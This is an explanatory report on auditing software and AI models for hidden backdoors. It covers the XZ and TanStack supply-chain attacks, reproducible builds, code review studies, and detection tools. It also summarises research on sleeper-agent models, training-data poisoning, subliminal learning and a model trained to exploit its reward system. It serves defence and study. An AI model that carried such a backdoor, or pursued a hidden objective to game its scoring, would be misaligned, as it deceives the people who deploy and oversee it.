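Testing costs rise quickly as an audit's scope lists more updates. Four sets of training data and three levels of precision make 12 finished models, and putting a control model through the same steps doubles that to 24 rounds of testing. Most owners don't need all of these. An owner who already knows which data and precision to use can make the updates first and have the auditor test the finished file, so the verdict needs to cover only that file. The owner then learns of a bad result only after paying for the training. For most owners,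 this probably still gives the most assurance for the money, provided the auditor also tests the original model to show whether its behaviour has changed.

### When the verdict lapses

A verdict stops being useful as soon as the owner replaces the file. It can also go out of date while the file stays the same. Somebody may publish an attack that the tests would have missed, which is what re-assessment is for. The owner may take a model that only answered questions and connect it to an email or payment system, where the same behaviour can do more damage. Staff may also notice something odd that nobody can explain.

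People don't reliably notice such events, so the verdict also needs a fixed end date. No experiment shows how long a verdict should last. Six months would match the EU code's reporting interval and seems more sensible than the two years common in software certification, given how recent most attacks on models are. An end date limits how long people rely on a verdict that may have been wrong from the start, but it doesn't protect against a payload timed to trigger next week.

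### A sample verdict

The wording also has to allow for chance. Finding no brand names in 1,500 answers doesn't prove the rate is zero. If the true rate were 0.2%, a tester would still see none about one time in twenty. An invented verdict for the hospital's model might read as follows:

> The auditors tested three files: the model as downloaded on 10 November 2026, the same model after the hospital fine-tuned it on version 3 of its discharge-letter data, and that fine-tuned model after quantization to 4 bits. The appendix lists the hashes of all three and the settings for both updates. The auditors gave each file 1,500 questions typical of staff use and found no unrequested brand names in the answers, so such names probably appear in no more than about 0.2% of each file's answers to questions like these. The three files refused 2.7% to 3.1% of harmless requests, compared with 2.6% to 3.2%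 for a control model that went through the same updates. The auditors did not test for other harmful behaviour, and they could have missed a payload that responds to a phrase or situation outside the test questions. The verdict does not cover any other version of the model, including one the hospital makes by repeating the same training. It lapses on 10 May 2027, or earlier if the hospital alters the files or gives the model access to new tools, if somebody publishes an attack that these tests would miss, or if staff report behaviour that nobody can explain.

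## Checking where a program or model came from

To justify trusting versions of a model that nobody has tested, an auditor needs a reliable record of who made the model, what data they used and what steps they followed. This record is called the model's provenance. Software engineers have built several tools for making and checking such records, and some require much more trust than others.

### Signatures and bills of materials

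A digital signature is the most common of these tools and the weakest. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, which rules out a swap by a download site or by someone on the network. The signature doesn't prove that the key belongs to the person named on it. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a Debian developer's audit of the XZ packages, recommends comparing the key with one that the person has published elsewhere. The XZ archives would have passed both checks, because the attacker was their authorised signer.

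A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, with their versions and ideally their hashes. It is most useful after somebody else has found a problem. When the XZ Utils backdoor was disclosed on 29 March 2024, an organisation with good lists could have searched them for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 and quickly found the machines to fix. A day earlier, those versions would have looked like ordinary releases of a compression library.

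Someone also has to check that a program's bill of materials, the list of its components, is accurate. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, compares these lists to the files in which Debian records what went into each build. He points out that a 2021 US policy required such lists for government software but only recommended the reproducible builds that could verify them.

### Build attestations

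A build attestation is a signed statement from the system that built a package, recording which source and process the system used. The best-known framework for attestations is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose Build track defines three levels above zero. At level 1 a record exists, which helps catch mistakes, but anyone can forge it. At level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs the record, so tampering after the build becomes detectable. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing keys away from the code it is building.

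Intruders exploited the gap between levels 2 and 3 on 11 May 2026. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), they published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, some under the name of the AI company Mistral. They planted code in a cache that TanStack's release process later loaded, then used that code to steal the credential that proved the process's identity. They did not need to forge the attestations on the malicious packages, which named the correct repository, build service and release process.

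Several reports said that the packages had valid level 3 attestations. The SLSA project says that the signatures were valid but the build service met only level 2, and that the isolation required at level 3 would have blocked this route. A customer who checked for the expected builder would have noticed nothing wrong. A cruder sign was that both release runs that published the packages had ended in failure after the project's own tests caught a problem, but standard tools for verifying attestations don't check for that.

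Even with a level 3 attestation, someone still has to judge the source code. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* acknowledges that the framework does not directly address a malicious producer, though it may force the producer to put harmful code in the public source, where people can find it. If XZ's users had insisted on archives that a trustworthy service built from the repository, Tan could not have added the altered build script by hand. Tan would have had to put it in the repository, where Collin might have read it. SLSA 1.2 also has levels for source code, so a customer can require evidence that somebody reviewed each change.

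Steindler, in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems*, reports that all five services are moving from traditional signatures to attestations. Individual projects have been slow to adopt them. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026), a count by one pseudonymous developer, found attestations on six of the 50 most-downloaded packages in April 2026, three years after npm introduced them. If that count is roughly right, a missing attestation is too common to be suspicious.

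### Reproducible builds and the compiler problem

With a reproducible build, users no longer have to trust a single build service, because an intruder would have to compromise everyone who repeats the build to escape notice. A rebuild of the TanStack packages on separate machines would not have used the poisoned files, so the result would have differed from what the intruders published. Levsen ranks timestamps first among the usual obstacles to reproducibility, followed by the names of the folders where the build ran.

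But people who rebuild a program independently may all use the same compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password while translating it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the alteration, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source and add both alterations to every new compiler it builds. After compiling this version once, the attacker restores the clean source. Both programs' source code is now clean, but every compiler built with the compromised one inherits the attack. Rebuilding doesn't expose it, because everybody who starts with the same compromised compiler gets the same result.

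David A. Wheeler published a reply called diverse double-compiling in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester needs the suspect compiler A, its source code s, and a second compiler T from somewhere else. A(s) is the program that A produces from s.

1. The tester checks that A(s) is identical to A. An honest compiler passes, but so does one with Thompson's attack.
2. The tester compiles the same source with the other compiler, which gives B = T(s). B consists of different machine instructions from A, but it should behave as s describes.
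3. The tester uses B to compile s again. If A is honest, A and B follow the same rules for translating code, so B(s) should match A bit for bit.

If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, the final comparison shows a mismatch. T can have its own faults, and even backdoors, as long as they don't affect this compilation in the same way. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the widely used GCC compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

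The Guix distribution builds its tools in stages from a starting program of 357 bytes, which is short enough for a person to check (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*).

### Would reproducible builds have caught XZ?

Rebuilding the released XZ Utils archive would not have exposed the backdoor. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, point out that reproducibility doesn't help if the build starts from compromised source. Comparing the archive with the public repository is more useful.

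| Check on XZ 5.6.0 | Result |
|---|---|
| Verify the archive's signature | Valid |
| Look it up in a bill of materials | An ordinary component, until the disclosure |
| Rebuild the Debian package from the archive | Normally the same backdoored library |
| Compare the archive's files with the repository | The altered script appears among many legitimate differences |
| Build from both and compare the libraries | They differ, if the build meets the backdoor's conditions |

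Legitimate differences between a release archive and its source repository make it hard to find malicious ones by comparing files. In a later, clean release of XZ, Optimized by Otto found more than 50 files in the archive that were not in the repository, including a generated script of 26,434 lines. The audit concludes that a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor.

That is probably true when a person reads the differences, but a computer could regenerate each file and look for mismatches. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) describes a project that rebuilds release archives from their repositories. It succeeded for five programs, all of which Josefsson had released himself with reproducibility in mind. He also tried XZ 5.8.1 but gave up because he could not reconstruct the combination of tools the maintainer had used. The method needs cooperation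 from the people who make the releases. Malka notes that the PostgreSQL database project already makes its archives reproducible.

Malka, a developer of the NixOS distribution, tested a way around this. He built XZ once from the released archive and once from the repository, then compared the resulting libraries. Differences in manuals and generated scripts don't matter in this test unless they change the program. A clean version of XZ gave identical libraries, as expected.

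At first, the backdoored version also produced identical libraries from the archive and the repository. The backdoor was added only during a Debian or RPM package build, and NixOS packages are neither, so it was in neither library. When Malka changed the build to satisfy that condition, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210. Malka admits in a footnote that his title is a little catchy, because the unmodified test would have found nothing on NixOS.

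On Debian, the ordinary package build met the condition, but nobody was making a second build from the repository to compare it with. The same comparison there would very likely have raised an alarm when version 5.6.0 arrived, even if no one had understood the build scripts or distrusted Tan.

An attacker who expected this comparison would have behaved differently. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a Debian mailing-list discussion, Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had used the repository, the attacker would have put the script that was missing from it there. Another participant replied that more developers build and test the repository version, so somebody might have noticed. Both are reasonable guesses. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running the phases of a build in isolation from one another, which prevents the XZ scripts from getting the payload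 into the library and doesn't require comparing anything.

### What Debian checks today

Debian began enforcing reproducibility in May 2026. *Bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that the project's software now blocks new packages from the testing edition if an independent rebuild doesn't match. It also blocks updates to packages that are no longer reproducible. Maintainers can request exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

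Fairly few Debian packages still cannot be reproduced. Levsen reported that 97.2% of the packages planned for Debian's next release were reproducible on ordinary PC processors, with 512 source packages still failing. For security updates to the current release, the figure was 82.7%, but only 15 source packages were failing. Five or six independent services were rebuilding Debian packages at the time, and Levsen asked for more so that users would not have to trust him alone.

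Gevers explained in a follow-up that the test checks whether someone can reproduce the programs that Debian's users install. This would detect differences between the source package and the finished program. The XZ attacker exploited a difference at an earlier step, between the project's repository and its release archive, so the backdoored version could have passed the new rule.

Debian has made less progress on that earlier step. In 2024 Lins and colleagues examined about 61 packages that popular server programs depend on and found that only ten used the archive a hosting platform generates from the repository. They could not establish where the code of nine others came from. The Debian Wiki now advises packagers to import a project's repository directly and treats the release archive as an intermediate product. A new service, tag2upload, lets developers upload a package by signing a particular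 version in Debian's own repository. Whitton (2026), who co-designed it, dates its launch to February 2026, and LWN's *Debian's tag2upload considered stable* (2026) reports that about 95% of uploads succeed. Developers can still use the older methods, and according to Optimized by Otto, there is no known Debian system that checks whether a package's original source came from the project it names.

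### Signed models and AI bills of materials

Model signing works in nearly the same way as software signing. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry group behind SLSA, released a stable tool for it in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A standard signature format followed in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files. According to NVIDIA, this lets a user verify them all at once.

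NVIDIA signs all of its own models in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, has also integrated the format, and IBM's *Signature verification* gives instructions for checking its Granite models. These are large publishers, but their use of signing doesn't show how many of the models people download are signed, or how many people check the signatures.

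Google (2025) describes model signing as a way to verify that the model in use is exactly the one its developers created. An auditor can use it to tie a verdict to a signed list of files, but it doesn't help if the developer planted the payload. A signature also stops matching when the owner fine-tunes or quantizes the model, so the owner has to sign the new files and record which signed model they came from.

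An AI bill of materials can hold that record. SPDX and CycloneDX, the main formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. A good entry for a hospital's model would give the hash of the original model, the version of the discharge letters, and the program and settings used for each update. It would also trace the original model back to its own sources, since the hospital's list is of little use if it ends with a file that a stranger uploaded. As with software, anyone can write a false list, but a model's list is harder to check because rebuilding a large model costs much more than rebuilding a compression library.

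### Why repeating a training run is harder than repeating a build

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 language model, from December 2024, gives unusually complete figures for a large training run. The company used 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips. At the report's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, repeating the run would cost:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

Repeating the training on a cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek had, would take about 57 days. These figures exclude the earlier research and trial runs. By contrast, an auditor could rebuild XZ on a laptop in minutes and do it again if something went wrong.

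Even someone with the money to repeat the training would probably not get identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when computed from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. Training involves a huge number of additions across many chips, and their order can depend on which chip finishes first. Each small discrepancy then affects the next adjustment of the weights. Large runs also have to recover from breakdowns. In 2024, Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 models.

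Engineers can remove much of this variation, though this slows training somewhat. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeated training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia chip. Their largest model had 117 million weights, and nobody is known to have repeated a run bit for bit for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

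The third obstacle is missing training data. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 but not the text it was trained on, and most other companies that release weights do the same. The text may contain copyrighted or personal material, and it is a commercial secret. Without it, an outsider with $5.6 million could train a similar model but could not repeat V3's training to check where its weights came from.

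Repeating only the last stages of training is more realistic. DeepSeek used only about 5,000 of its processor hours on them, which comes to $10,000 at the same price. If a publisher released the data for those stages, an auditor could afford to repeat them. But a clean result would cover only those stages, and someone could have planted a payload earlier.

### Checking parts of a run

Researchers have looked for ways to verify training without repeating all of it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that the developer save the weights at regular intervals, together with a record of the data used in each interval. A verifier then repeats the training for some of the intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

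For a model like V3, repeating 10 intervals out of 1,000 would cost about $56,000. If the developer had done something undeclared in 50 of the intervals (5%), the verifier would have about a 40% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰), but only a 1% chance if it happened in a single interval. The verifier also has to accept small numerical differences, and other researchers have forged convincing records by exploiting that tolerance. This is a particular problem for detecting update-activated backdoors, because the quantization experiments show that small changes in weights can have large effects.

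Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a check based on a model's tendency to predict text slightly better just after training on it. A verifier with weights saved during training can test whether this improvement appears for the declared data when the developer says it was used. This takes far less computation than retraining. The check is better at catching data that the developer falsely claims to have used than at finding a few hidden additions.

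Cryptographers can in principle prove that every training step followed the declared procedure without revealing the data. This is currently much too slow for large models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

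Attested training relies on hardware instead. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying the program and data that went in, much like a level 3 build service. Recent Nvidia chips support this for AI, with only a modest loss of speed in many uses. But the developer under suspicion owns the hardware and may be able to tamper with it. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted signing keys from such processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Attested training would still stop an outside intruder from quietly changing a run, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it to stop a determined developer with access to the machines.

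### Open training data and what it leaves unsolved

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases the training data, code, and intermediate and final weights of its OLMo language models. EleutherAI, a research group, did the same in 2023 for its Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights, and included the exact order of the training data.

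When a model is released with its training data and code, an auditor can check parts of the training run without the developer's permission. The auditor can search the data for a suspicious phrase, and the Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. The auditor can also inspect the training code. Attacks such as Gloaguen and colleagues' depend on an unusual training procedure, so a developer who used one would have to publish either that procedure or code that does not produce the released weights. However, most organisations choose a model for its abilities, and many of the most capable models are released without their training data.

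A model can be compromised even if the record of how it was made is complete and honest. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make language models of every size they tested, up to 13 billion weights, produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. For the largest model, the documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. A developer who had unknowingly collected them from the web could have signed the dataset, published it and trained on it in sealed hardware, and the record would have passed every check. The summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires is far too coarse to reveal them.

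Reading all the data might not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those lists. The lists contained nothing about owls, yet the rate at which the second model named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to more than 60%. The effect generally appeared only if both models had started from the same original model, so it resembles Thompson's attack, in which a compromised compiler passes on a backdoor even though the source code looks clean. Developers now train many models on text that other models wrote. An auditor who finds such text in a bill of materials needs to know which model produced it and where that model came from.

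## Reading source code and reading model weights

An auditor who can't rely on the record of where a program or model came from can still try to read its source code or weights. Programmers routinely review each other's code, and researchers have measured how often they miss harmful code. Weights are much harder to read, and there is little evidence that anyone could find a dormant payload in them.

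### What human reviewers miss

Reviewers find far more security flaws when asked to look for them. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 people, most of them experienced professional developers, reviewed 160 lines of Java with two planted flaws. One flaw wrote users' passwords to a log file after a database error. The other scrambled passwords with MD5, a method that attackers learned to defeat long ago. Of the 33 reviewers given no security instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. In a group told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. A checklist added little, even when every item on it was relevant to the code.

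The one uninstructed reviewer who spotted the password leak worked at a bank that warns its staff about that mistake. Many of the others said they had focused on something else, such as whether the code was tidy. An auditor who hears that someone reviewed a program should therefore ask what the reviewer was looking for.

Developers can miss a vulnerability even when told to look. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), many of the 146 participants overlooked a missing check on user input, even after a prompt, unless the code showed a familiar attack pattern. Someone hiding a payload will avoid such patterns.

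Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found that security problems came up in under 1% of review discussions in two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt, which could mean that such problems were rare or that reviewers rarely noticed them. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews at Google's Chromium OS project that had caught a security flaw with reviews that had missed one. According to the summary in *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), there were 516 of the first kind and 374 of the second. Longer reviews did better, and reviewers missed more when a change touched many directories. (The two totals don't give a catch rate, because the researchers picked the cases for comparison.)

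### The University of Minnesota's patches to Linux

Most of these flaws were accidents or imitations of accidents. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to know how the developers of the Linux kernel would cope with a contributor who meant harm. Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, began with past bugs of one dangerous type, in which a program uses memory it has already given up. They counted the bugs that maintainers caught in review between 2015 and 2020 (C) and those that got through and came to light later (E), and defined the catch rate as:

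C / (C + E)

The rate was 56.6% for the baseline group of bugs, but only 19.4% for bugs that depended on two pieces of code running at the same time. The true rates are probably lower, since E leaves out undiscovered bugs.

In August 2020, the researchers also sent the kernel developers their own patches under false names. There were five, according to LWN's account, quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an honest bug fix sent from the wrong account, and another was meant to introduce a bug but turned out to be valid. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers rejected all three, though not always because of the bug.

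Three patches are too few to prove that kernel review works, though some people took the result that way. Maintainers who stop 95% of such patches would stop all three about 86% of the time (0.95³), but those who stop only 56.6% would still do so about 18% of the time. A patch rejected for some other reason could also get through later, because the sender can fix that problem and try again.

The main objection was ethical. Security researchers wrote to the conference that had accepted the paper (*Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*), saying it appeared to report experiments on people, namely the kernel's developers. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper in April 2021, apologised for wasting reviewers' effort without their "knowledge or permission", and said they didn't want the paper to be a model for other researchers. Companies often test their staff with fake phishing emails,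 but someone in authority approves those tests first. Wu and Lu could have arranged the same with a few senior kernel developers.

The affair also showed how much work it takes to re-examine one contributor's past patches. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) covers the kernel board's review of all known patches from the paper's authors, and in a comment there, David A. Wheeler counts 85 developers who helped. They still missed an account, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added four patches that a visiting student had sent from a private address. The kernel side made mistakes too. In an April 2021 message, someone on that side accused the university of bad faith, although developer Pavel Machek pointed out that it had deceived nobody that year. He asked whether the kernel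 developers also owed an apology.

### Tools that look for suspicious conditions

TriggerScope, a research tool for Android apps, looks for logic bombs without running the app. It finds every place where the code compares the time, the phone's location or an incoming text message with a fixed value. It then checks whether the code that each comparison controls calls a sensitive function, such as one that reads the phone's identity number or opens a network connection. Its developers reported a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%.

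In *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, Samhi and Bartel (2021) rebuilt a logic bomb detector from its published description because its developers could not share it. They ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analyzing 405,810 and flagged 99,651. About 70,000 of the flagged apps looked clean to all of the dozens of antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Counting these as false alarms gives a rate of 17.2% of the apps analyzed. Over 98% of the suspicious conditions involved time, which games, reminders and news apps all have innocent reasons to check.

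Samhi and Bartel then tried to reach the published 0.3%. One way was to cut more than 90% of the entries from the list of sensitive functions, but the tool then missed between 70% and 95% of malicious apps, up from 45.7% with the full list. Their version may differ from the original in a detail that the description left out, though TriggerScope's developers read the new paper and raised no significant objection.

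A later tool, *Difuzer* (2021), looks for conditions that are unusual compared with those in ordinary apps. A manual check of 102 apps that Difuzer had flagged found that the alarm was false in 72. TriggerScope's method raised 37 alarms on the same apps, of which 35 were false. The comparison favours Difuzer because it includes only apps that Difuzer flagged.

These tools are more useful to somebody who already suspects a particular program. When Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand, the tool's output led them to the malicious code in under two minutes on average. An auditor checking one important program has time to follow up every alarm, but an app store checking half a million doesn't. Neither tool would have helped a reader of the XZ repository, because the payload was in test files rather than in readable code.

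### Automated audits in 2026

*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, which runs the program as well as reading it. Lily feeds the program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for behaviour typical of a backdoor. It then checks whether the code responsible is part of the latest change, which avoids repeating false alarms about old code at every update.

AI agents can also search compiled programs when the source code is unavailable. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave agents standard reverse-engineering tools and asked them to find the function that contained a planted backdoor. One of the team, Michał Kowalczyk, belongs to Dragon Sector, which analysed the Newag trains. The table combines Lily's results with two of the later scores from Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*.

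| System | What it examined | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | Single changes to source code | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% |

At Lily's false-alarm rate for single changes, a project that accepts 10,000 changes a year would get about 20 false alarms, few enough for its maintainers to check. But the test included only 13 backdoored changes, so the 90% is a rough figure.

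The results for compiled programs call for more caution. The backdoors were fairly obvious, and the benchmark has only 33 tasks, too few for a score of zero false alarms to show that the true rate is close to zero. Across all the models tested, 28% of the answers about clean programs were false alarms. Grabowski and colleagues want fewer than one false alarm in 100,000, since nearly all software is clean. These scores date from early 2026, and newer models have probably improved on them.

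One failure resembles the Siemens case. Claude Opus 4.6, which found 49% of the backdoors, located the planted function in one program and noted that it ran commands from a text string. It then concluded that this was probably a normal feature and moved on without checking where the text came from, so it missed that anyone who could send the server a network message could supply the text.

AI reviewers of source code have similar trouble with context. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, built 208 attacks on ten real projects and tested six combinations of AI model and review tool. The reviewers caught 50–60% of the attacks when they examined one proposed change at a time, but only 16–22% when they examined 24 changes together, most of them harmless. The extra material evidently distracted the reviewers more than it helped them.

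Auditors comparing code-review tools should count correct explanations as well as correct verdicts. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit on twelve changes with confirmed security holes. It blocked ten of them but correctly explained the hole in only four. In one case it flagged how the program displayed a secret, while the real hole gave users access to other people's projects. A developer who fixed only the flagged problem would have left the hole open.

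### Comparing weights

Reading weights line by line is pointless, so researchers look for statistical traces of a backdoor. One proposed trace can be checked using only the suspect model. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reported that in image classifiers with a backdoor, the final-layer weights for the attacker's chosen class tend to be larger than those for other classes. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for the same pattern in language models that process program code and did not find it.

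An auditor with two versions of a model can subtract one from the other, but after fine-tuning the overall size of the difference is of little help, because many small changes can add up to the same total as one large change. If training changes each of a billion weights by 0.0001, the overall difference, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is about 3.2, the same as if only one weight had changed by 3.2. The one large change would be obvious in a list, but none of the billion small ones would stand out.

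*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) looks for a pattern across the small changes. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the few directions that account for most of the change. A direction here is a particular combination of the numbers the model computes as it runs. A monitor flags any input that pushes those numbers unusually far along one of these directions, and it needs neither the trigger nor the training data. On language models with a backdoor that switched off their safeguards, the monitor stopped up to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.2% of normal inputs.

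This is an impressive result, but the backdoors were active from the start. No published test appears to have tried the method on an update-activated backdoor, and it is unclear which two versions an auditor should compare. Subtracting the downloaded model from the owner's fine-tuned version gives only the effect of the owner's harmless data, because the attacker's changes are in both versions and cancel out.

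Comparing the downloaded model with the one it was built from makes more sense, if the auditor can get a trustworthy copy of the original. Gloaguen and colleagues, for instance, started from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which anyone can download. The difference between the two models would include whatever the attacker did, but also any honest training, such as the extra Galician in Gloaguen and colleagues' larger model. An attacker can always add some honest training to explain the difference.

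### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns text into an answer. Unlike the weights, they change with every input, and they can reveal something about how the model processes that input.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested models that they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. They recorded a model's activations for a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and took the difference. They then scored the activations for each test input against that difference. A randomly chosen input that led to misbehaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. But the test inputs contained the triggers. The researchers also noted that the signal might be a side effect of how they had trained the models, so a backdoor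 planted differently might not produce it.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find traces of fine-tuning without a trigger. The researchers gave an original model and its fine-tuned version the same text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the differences in their activations over the first few words. When they added this average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. The method worked on models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The traces came from training on a single narrow subject, and mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened them.

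This could be worth trying on an update-activated backdoor. If a model starts to advertise hamburgers after training on mathematics, the difference between the versions before and after training might contain something about hamburgers as well as mathematics. In a control model, the difference should contain only mathematics. No published experiment appears to have tested this. A payload that also needs a keyword would be harder to find this way, because the unrelated text would not include the keyword.

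Measuring activations gives more detail about what the model does with the tested inputs, but no information about other inputs and no direct information about the updated model.

### Interpretability and individual neurons

Interpretability researchers want to go further and explain what the parts of a model do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only put questions to the model and failed. This shows that access helps, but the training data contained strong clues, and the model was pursuing its goal during the audit, whereas a payload that hasn't yet been activated gives a team less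 evidence.

A neuron is one of the small units inside each layer. For years the standard view was that each neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, so researchers trained separate tools to disentangle them, which adds another source of error. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable as they are. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

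If this holds for other models, an auditor could in principle go through a list of what each neuron does, which would be much closer to reading code than anything available before. But Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model has 458,752 of these neurons, so if 10% couldn't be explained, the auditor would be left with about 46,000 unexplained neurons. Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't tell the auditor what thousands of them do together, just as a list of a program's functions doesn't explain the program.

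Dormancy can also make a backdoor's neurons hard to label. Researchers usually work out what a neuron does by finding the text that activates it most strongly. *Fine-Pruning* suggested that the neurons that carry a backdoor may stay quiet on clean data, so ordinary text might give them no label, or the wrong one. An auditor could look closely at quiet neurons, but clean models have some too. Nobody is known to have tested the late-2026 neuron work on an update-activated backdoor, and the same is true of weight and activation comparisons.

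### Backdoors that nobody can detect

There is a theoretical limit to what any of these methods can achieve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proved that some backdoors are undetectable, in the sense that no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. For any such test T:

Pr[T flags a backdoored model] − Pr[T flags a clean model] ≈ 0

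A test that flags 90% of these backdoored models must also flag about 90% of clean ones, which makes it useless.

The two main results assume different things about the auditor. The first applies to any classifier, but assumes the auditor can only query it. Inputs that carry a valid digital signature trigger the backdoor, so finding one without the attacker's secret key is as hard as forging a signature. An auditor who could inspect the model's internals might well notice the part that checks signatures.

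The second result holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models, in which part of the network consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

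Today's language models are not in that narrower class, since training adjusts nearly all their weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the second result to them, but only if the publisher first scrambles the model with encryption-like obfuscation, which is far too slow to use at present. Neither paper shows that backdoors in general are undetectable. The ones in the experiments above came from ordinary training methods, which may well leave traces. The proofs do rule out a universal detector, so a clean result from any inspection tool means only that the tool found none of the kinds of backdoor it can recognise.

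*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove a backdoor without finding it, for some simple kinds of task. Suppose the correct answers follow a straight-line rule such as f(x) = 3x, and the user wants f(5) but fears that 5 triggers the backdoor. The user can pick a random number, say 17, add it to 5, ask the model for f(22) and f(17), and subtract to get 66 − 51 = 15. This gives the right answer without sending the model the number 5. Repeating the process with other random numbers guards against an occasional wrong answer.

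This works because the user knows in advance what kind of rule the correct answers follow. Nobody has such a rule for language. For example, the answer to a medical question can't be reconstructed by subtracting the answers to two random questions. The other obvious way to remove a backdoor without finding it is to retrain the model on clean data, but in some models that update triggers the backdoor.

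### Where weights are harder to read, and where they are easier

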